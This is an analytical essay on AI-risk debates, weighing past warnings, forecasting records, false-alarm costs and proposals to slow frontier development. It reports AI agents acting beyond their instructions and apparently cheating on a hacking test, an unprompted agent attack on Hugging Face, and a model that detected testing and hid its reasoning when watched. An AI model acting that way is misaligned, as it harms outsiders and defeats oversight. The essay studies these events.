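The warning that agents would act outside their instructions has therefore come true. It is still unclear whether people could permanently lose control of them. These agents were taking a hacking test and seem to have been trying to pass it, which is a much narrower goal than taking over the world. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, nevertheless wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She has seen more of the evidence than almost anyone, but no one has a way to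 measure how close an incident comes to a takeover.

More research could narrow the disagreement. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, and search the training data for similar incidents. Developers might be able to remove the cause if training had rewarded the agents for cheating. If the behaviour still came back after that, the larger fear would be harder to dismiss.

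### Sorting the claims

Each of these warnings contained more than one claim, and the claims have fared differently.

| Claim | How people put it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| People could use GPT-2 to write convincing fake news and propaganda | Reason for a precaution | Borne out in tests |
| People would misuse GPT-2 on a large scale | Possibility, given as a reason for a precaution | Not borne out by November 2019 |
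| Without a pause, we risk losing control of civilisation | Question, with a demand for a pause | Not yet testable |
| Chatbots may help beginners make a virus | Conditional on how capable the models are | Large benefit not borne out for mid-2025 models |
| AI agents will act outside their instructions | Prediction | Borne out |
| People will permanently lose control of AI agents | Conditional on much stronger systems | Not yet testable |

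We can't work out a rate of false alarms from this table, because it includes only famous warnings and splitting them up differently would change the count. But the claims that came true were about what AI systems can do, while the two that did not were about what people would manage to do with them. A warning about misuse can describe the technology correctly and still turn out wrong, because a spammer also has to find the tool worth using, and a beginner in a laboratory also has to keep cells alive.

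Nobody can yet test the two claims that matter most. They would come true only in a disaster, so neither sceptics nor believers can point to an outcome that supports their view.

### How well did forecasters do?

Forecasters have made a similar pair of mistakes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters also predicted how fast AI would improve, and in 2025 the institute compared some of those forecasts with events. In July 2025, AI systems had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent.

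In the biology trial, forecasters erred in the other direction. Before the results came out, experts and superforecasters predicted that 27 per cent of people with AI would complete the central tasks, against 12 per cent of those without it. The true figures were 5.2 per cent with AI and 6.6 per cent without. The forecasters had expected the work to be easier than it was, with or without AI, and AI to more than double the success rate.

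One olympiad and one trial do not prove a rule, but they suggest that AI may pass tests sooner than forecasters expect and change what ordinary people can do later than they expect. These two errors would bias a forecast of catastrophe in opposite directions, which makes it hard to correct. The superforecasters who gave such low odds to an AI gold medal also gave low odds to extinction, and they may have underestimated that risk because they expected slower progress. But someone who raises their estimate for this reason should also ask whether each new ability will have as much effect in practice as its test results suggest.

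### "They said that last time"

Sceptics often argue that people called GPT-2 dangerous, then called anything beyond GPT-4 dangerous, and nothing happened either time, so there is no reason to listen to them about the next model. Scott Alexander calls this the generalized anti-caution argument.

He compares it to an argument about an experimental drug. A doctor says that nobody knows whether 100 milligrams is safe, but people take it and are fine. The doctor tells them not to go any higher, and they take 250 and then 500 milligrams without harm. By now they think the doctor is a fraud, and they take 1,000 milligrams and die.

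The doctor never said that 100 milligrams would kill anyone, so the safe doses did not prove him wrong. They were still evidence against him, because a harmless drug would have produced the same results. A made-up example about AI shows how strong this kind of evidence is.

Suppose we give even odds that no future model will ever be dangerous. If one will be, the danger is equally likely to begin at any of the next ten steps in AI's development. There are then 20 equally likely possibilities. In ten of them there is never any danger, and in each of the other ten it begins at a different step. Each safe step rules out one of the ten possibilities in which danger begins.

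After four safe steps, 16 possibilities remain. Six of them lead to a dangerous model, so the chance that any model will be dangerous has fallen from 50 per cent to 37.5 per cent. But the chance that the danger begins at the next step has risen from 5 per cent to 6.25 per cent, because that happens in one of the 16.

| Safe steps so far | Chance of danger at any later step | Chance that it begins at the next step |
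|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 6.25% |
| 8 | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 9 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

The sceptic is right that a run of safe models should make us less worried about AI as a whole, but it doesn't follow that the next model must be safer than the last. For the $10 trillion catastrophe in the earlier examples, the risky precaution with a 6 per cent threshold was not worth taking before the first step, but it is worth taking before the fifth.

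This result depends on assuming that the danger is equally likely to begin at each of the ten steps. Suppose we had instead thought that any danger had an 80 per cent chance of beginning in the first four. The chance of it beginning at the next step would then fall from 10 per cent at the start to less than 3 per cent after four safe steps. People who thought GPT-2 and its immediate successors were the most likely to cause a disaster should therefore be much calmer now.

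The sceptic's argument also works better if models are like repeated doses of the same size. Suppose every model carries the same chance of disaster, and we start by treating every value of that chance from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After four safe models, the chance that the next one is disastrous falls from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent. This is how we come to trust a type of aircraft that has flown safely for years.

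When millions of people use a model for a year without a catastrophe, that is good evidence that this model, used in these ways, will not cause one. It is much weaker evidence about the next model's new abilities, which nobody has yet used at that scale. For example, the safe use of GPT-2 is very little evidence that a system able to break into other companies' computers is safe.

How much credibility a person should lose after a quiet period depends on the odds they gave. Someone who put the chance of disaster at 50 per cent for each step would have given four safe steps in a row a 1 in 16 chance. Someone using the ten-step example would have given them an 80 per cent chance. Four safe steps are about 13 times as likely on the second view, so after seeing them we should trust the first person a good deal less. Neither OpenAI in 2019 nor the letter of 2023 gave any odds, so it is difficult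 to show whether their warnings were right or wrong.

The doctor's position also has a weakness. In the example, the danger disappears after ten safe steps because we said in advance that it would begin by then or never. The doctor set no such limit, and if he always says that the next dose might be the fatal one, no result will ever change his mind. People who warn about AI can avoid this by saying what they expect to see if they are right, and by when.

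### The cost of crying wolf

A false alarm may make people ignore the next warning. Researchers have studied this mostly with storms, where officials issue many warnings and can soon see which were needed.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. When that share was higher by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much places differ, deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher. Simmons and Sutter allowed for other differences between places, but this kind of comparison can't fully rule out their influence.

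People don't always stop heeding warnings after a false alarm. In the summer of 1996, two hurricanes threatened the South Carolina coast, and both came ashore elsewhere. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied residents there and found, in *Crying Wolf* (1998), that the first false alarm had little influence on whether people left for the second storm. One needless evacuation may do little harm to trust where people know that hurricanes are real and that their paths are hard to predict.

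The way officials word a warning can also matter. In an experiment described in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had volunteers decide whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. Volunteers followed the advice they were given less when it had often been wrong, though slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no clear difference. They followed it more, and made better decisions, when the forecast included the probability of frost. If a forecast gives a 30 per cent chance of frost and the night stays mild, that doesn't mean the forecast was wrong.

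The costs of a warning include lost trust. In the earlier example, a harmless precaution against a 5 per cent chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe saved $125 billion on average. If a needless alarm today made people 10 percentage points less likely to take that precaution later, it would cost $12.5 billion on average, even if nobody spent anything responding to it.

This problem may be worse for AI than for the weather, because residents can see that a hurricane has turned out to sea, but no visible event would show that the threat of superintelligence had passed. The public also hears AI warnings from companies, charities and academics who disagree with one another, and may blame all of them when one exaggerates. Someone who remembers only that OpenAI once called a clumsy text generator too dangerous to publish may pay less attention to METR's report.

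But keeping quiet can damage trust too. If OpenAI had hidden the attack on Hugging Face to avoid alarming people and a journalist had found out, the public would have had good reason to doubt the company's next reassurance.

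## What does even-handed judgement require in practice?

People judging the arguments about AI should ask both sides for the same quality of evidence, and accept that one side may turn out to have more of it. Similarly, a fair referee applies the same rules to both teams, even if one gets more free kicks. Giving both teams the same number, whatever the players did, would be unfair to the team that committed fewer fouls.

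An even-handed person can consider over-reaction worse than under-reaction in some cases and better in others. They can require much stronger evidence of risk for a worldwide ban than for a cheap safety test, just as a fair criminal court demands more proof to convict than to acquit.

Some people try to be fair by giving each view half the weight. In the Forecasting Research Institute's group of 22, the worried experts put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. The average is about 10 per cent, which is half the worried group's estimate but more than 80 times the sceptics'. We could instead choose the figure that differs from both estimates by the same ratio, about 1.5 per cent. The invented $50 billion precaution is worth taking at 10 per cent, even with its dangerous side effect, but not at 1.5 per cent, even without the side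 effect. Both methods treat the two groups equally, but they lead to opposite decisions, and neither takes into account which group has the better reasons.

### Isolated demands for rigor

In *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), Scott Alexander describes people who apply a very strict standard only to claims they dislike. His example is the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, who thought that nobody could step into the same river twice. Suppose Heraclitus claims a neighbour's ox, arguing that it has changed and is no longer the ox the neighbour bought. He keeps his own oxen, which have changed just as much, even though his rule would mean that nobody could own anything if he applied it fairly.

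The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) cites the GPT-2 episode as a reason to demand evidence for any new forecast of catastrophe, but offers no evidence for its own warning that an international agreement on AI could bring in foreign limits on speech. The writer could reply that restrictions need stronger reasons than leaving people alone. That may justify a higher threshold for restricting AI, but it isn't evidence for the forecast about speech.

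Amodei is open to a similar complaint. He argues in detail that AI agents could get out of control, but in *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that Amodei mostly asserts, without arguing, that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter.

### The reversal test

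In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed another check and applied it to ways of making people more intelligent. If someone thinks that more of something would be bad, we ask her whether less of it would be good. If she thinks less would also be bad, she should explain why the present amount is best. If she can't, she may prefer it only because she is used to it.

Someone who opposes slowing AI development by 25% can ask whether she would want it to go 25% faster. If not, she needs a reason to think today's pace is right. That pace depends on things like how many chips factories can make and how much money investors will put in, and nobody chose it because it was best.

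She may have a good answer, for example that any sudden change would disrupt research. Bostrom and Ord designed a second version of the test for this kind of reply. Suppose a new technique is about to double the speed of AI development, and governments require extra safety tests that keep development at its old pace. Later the technique stops working. If she would still want to keep the safety tests, even though they now make development slower than it was at the start, she should ask why she didn't want them before.

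The reversal test detects bias only in people who prefer things as they are. People who want AI to go as fast as possible pass it, as do people who want it to stop. It is also unclear what counts as leaving AI alone when its pace is changing. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Halving that speed would be a drastic slowdown from November, but it would leave development close to its pace without AI's help.

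### Interested witnesses and unfair summaries

An even-handed reader discounts self-interested claims on both sides of the debate about AI risk. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI phoned President Trump in August 2026 to oppose a proposed industry self-regulatory body, saying it would entrench the three leading laboratories. A reader who discounts Amodei's support for common rules because Anthropic is ahead should also discount this opposition, since Meta and SpaceXAI were behind and Nvidia sells the chips. Whether the body would have entrenched the leaders depends on its rules, which anyone can read without trusting either side.

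We can also check whether we have understood an opponent by stating his view and asking him whether we have it right. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a harder version, the ideological Turing test, in which a person argues for a view he rejects and tries to pass as a supporter.

Amodei would reject the summary "Amodei wants to stop AI", because he writes that slowing down does not mean halting training or technical progress. Sacks would reject "Sacks thinks AI is harmless", since he tells AI companies in Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*, "If you can't control it, then don't do it." He might accept the summary that companies are responsible for what they build, already face lawsuits if it does harm, and can slow down without any new law.

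Because of the bias blind spot, people find it easier to apply these checks to their opponents than to themselves, so it helps to let an opponent do the checking.

### Twenty-two people who disagreed

The Forecasting Research Institute tried something close to this in April and May 2023. It called the project an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants were eleven experts worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They read about AI risk and discussed it with people from the other group, with a moderator present. The median expert spent 31 hours on the project, and the median superforecaster spent 80.

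Hardly anyone changed their mind. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that the disagreement was not due to either group lacking information or not having heard the other's arguments. That seems right for these 22 people, though they were few and had volunteered for weeks of argument. Any who had also taken part in the institute's 2022 tournament would already have heard many of the arguments.

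The gap did not come from different expectations about whether powerful AI was possible. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the researchers trace much of the gap to four other questions:

- How long will it take for AI to go far beyond human ability in every relevant field?
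- How often will AI systems develop goals that could lead to human extinction?
- Would it still be hard for a very advanced AI to kill everyone?
- How well will society respond to the danger?

The worried experts also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments helped much in predicting the future. More facts about AI may not settle that disagreement, because it is partly about how to use those facts.

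The groups' estimates were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, made this convergence its main lesson. The result shows that some sceptics take the danger seriously but expect it later. However, the question also included milder outcomes, so we can't tell how much of the agreement came from those and how much from the longer period.

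Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. A leading one was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, while the experts would be reassured if there were none by then. But the researchers expected even one of the best short-term questions to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap, so a few more years of evidence may not produce agreement.

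*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), later published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, presents the project's results as a study of the limits of adversarial collaboration. Both groups have since had new evidence to consider from the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents worked together without permission. That is part of what the METR question was about, but the attack did not show that the agents could survive an attempt to shut them down. A useful follow-up would be to ask the same 22 people the original questions again.

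### Promises made in advance

People can limit their own bias by saying, before the evidence arrives, what would make them tighten or relax a precaution. A minister might announce that she will restrict AI agents if they break out of the test environment in more than one in a thousand independent tests, and lift the restriction after a year below that rate. She will then find it harder to read the results as support for what she already believed.

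In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a scheme of this kind for AI companies. Evaluators test each new model for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers are told the result and pause related work. The developers then study the danger, add safeguards, and resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds. Because they all pause together, a company that reports a bad result is less likely to lose customers to rivals.

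One way such promises can fail is through an escape clause. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) notes that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it could relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. OpenAI had an understandable reason, since a company that keeps a strict rule alone may lose business without making the world safer. But if every company has such a clause, a single careless release can allow all of them to relax their requirements.

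The tests may also stop working. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers said they could not establish whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A promise to pause after a failed test therefore needs a rule for inconclusive tests.

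A third weakness is a promise to stop that doesn't specify what evidence would trigger it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The commentary *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* notes that he does not explain why he thinks the company would notice in time. Unless he names a finding that would change his mind, he could keep believing that safe AI is possible whatever happens.

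### The proposal to pace the frontier

By the time Amodei published his first essay on slowing down in September 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies had signed a letter asking the government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it helps build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, which showed that a group of agents can attack without being told to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

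His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law may forbid it.
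3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying those weak models for that purpose to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He argues that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

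In the second essay, published on 30 November, he outlined a law that would include risk assessments, audits and speed limits. The Straits Times reports that he recommended companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, but that Anthropic itself adopted a wait of only 14 days. If a company otherwise produced a new model every 60 days, adding 14 days would lengthen the cycle by about a quarter, while adding 75 days, the midpoint of his range, would more than double it. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

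### The objection about China

President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). Sacks thinks China is unlikely to join an agreement and will race ahead if America pauses. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that America is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

Amodei accepts part of this. He thinks democracies can safely slow down only by as much as their lead, so he also wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and better protection against model theft.

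Suppose limits on computing power slow American companies to eight months' worth of progress in a year while Chinese companies make twelve. An American lead of six and a half months would shrink to two and a half. But this assumes that Chinese companies can keep their speed without American models to learn from. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow America's lead. On these figures, the limits would probably shrink the American lead but not eliminate it.

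If companies instead delayed releasing finished models, the lead might not shrink. Elon Musk's endorsement of Amodei's plan seems closer to this version. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do nothing about recursive self-improvement inside the companies, which is Amodei's first concern.

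An agreement with China would also be hard to check. The New Indian Express column points out that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because countries could not detect them from a distance. Later treaties limited missiles, which satellites can count. But from outside, a data centre training a new AI looks the same as one answering users' questions. Amodei also asks China to cooperate while trying to widen America's lead over it. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called his plan an attempt to hold back China's AI.

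The column describes a mathematical model of such a race, developed at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses and the country behind speeds up to overtake it. In the model, this danger ends when the country behind comes to fear a catastrophe more, rather than when it has fewer chips. If the same is true of a real race, sharing evidence with Beijing about the Hugging Face attack might reduce the danger more than another export control would.

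### Competition and control

Sacks accuses the two leading companies of wanting competition law suspended so that they can form a cartel. His accusation applies mainly to the second step. Governments could partly address it by letting companies agree only on safety limits, and only until a set date.

He also argues that no new approval process is needed, because companies already face lawsuits for damage and customers avoid AI that behaves unpredictably. The New Indian Express column answers that the agents attacked outsiders, and customers have much less reason to punish a company for harm to someone else. Lawsuits can make the company pay for such harm, but only afterwards. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and says obeying a new law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

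In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the danger worse, but objects to letting the industry set its own pace. Embedded evaluators only partly address this objection. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors work for the regulator, while an AI company chooses its evaluators and can withhold some of their findings. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that companies have given evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

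### Checking the claims

Both sides rely on claims that people can investigate.

| Claim | Evidence so far | What should change minds |
|---|---|---|
| AI is greatly speeding up its own development | METR's finding about Anthropic | Similar or different results at other companies |
| Agents could soon do catastrophic damage | The Hugging Face attack shows the behaviour, but not the ability to do that much harm | Tests of newer agents on a sealed network |
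| Slowing down would cost America its lead | China is about half a year behind and learns from American models | How fast Chinese models improve when American releases slow down |
| Liability and customers are enough | They did not prevent the Hugging Face attack | Whether such attacks stop without new rules |
| Outside evaluators can check the companies | They have access, but less than the companies promised | Whether they can publish bad news without permission |

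Doing too little could lead to anything from another Hugging Face attack to a permanent loss of control. Doing too much could delay medicine, protect the leading firms or give up an advantage over China. Amodei has to take the delay to medicine seriously, because he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

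His botnet forecast alone would not justify every part of the plan. If the attack would do $300 billion of damage, a harmless $50 billion precaution that removed a quarter of the risk would be worth taking only if the attack were more than 67 per cent likely. Evaluators who cost $100 million and removed a hundredth of the risk would be worth paying for if the attack were more than about 3 per cent likely. The case for an expensive slowdown therefore depends on worse disasters, for which there is less evidence.

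The steps also differ in how easily people could undo them. A company could end a waiting period in a day, though it would not recover the lost time. It could also dismiss its evaluators, but they would still know its secrets. A lost lead over China might be permanent, and so might the spread of an AI that had copied itself across the internet. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, suggest preparing now so that a slowdown would be possible, while choosing measures that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. Sacks could support some of that preparation without agreeing that a slowdown is necessary, but he would still object to giving the leading companies special powers.

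Neither side has said clearly what would change its mind. Sacks proposed that the companies prove their sincerity by slowing down on their own, and Anthropic has since slowed down slightly. Sacks could fairly say that a 14-day wait is far shorter than what Amodei recommends for everyone. Amodei could reply that a longer wait would put Anthropic behind rivals that didn't wait. Evaluators could at least check whether the delays changed the company's actual schedule.

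In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large America's lead over China would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Someone who objects to slowing down because of China should say how many months of lead would be enough. Amodei should likewise say which test results would let Anthropic shorten its waiting period and which would make it stop.
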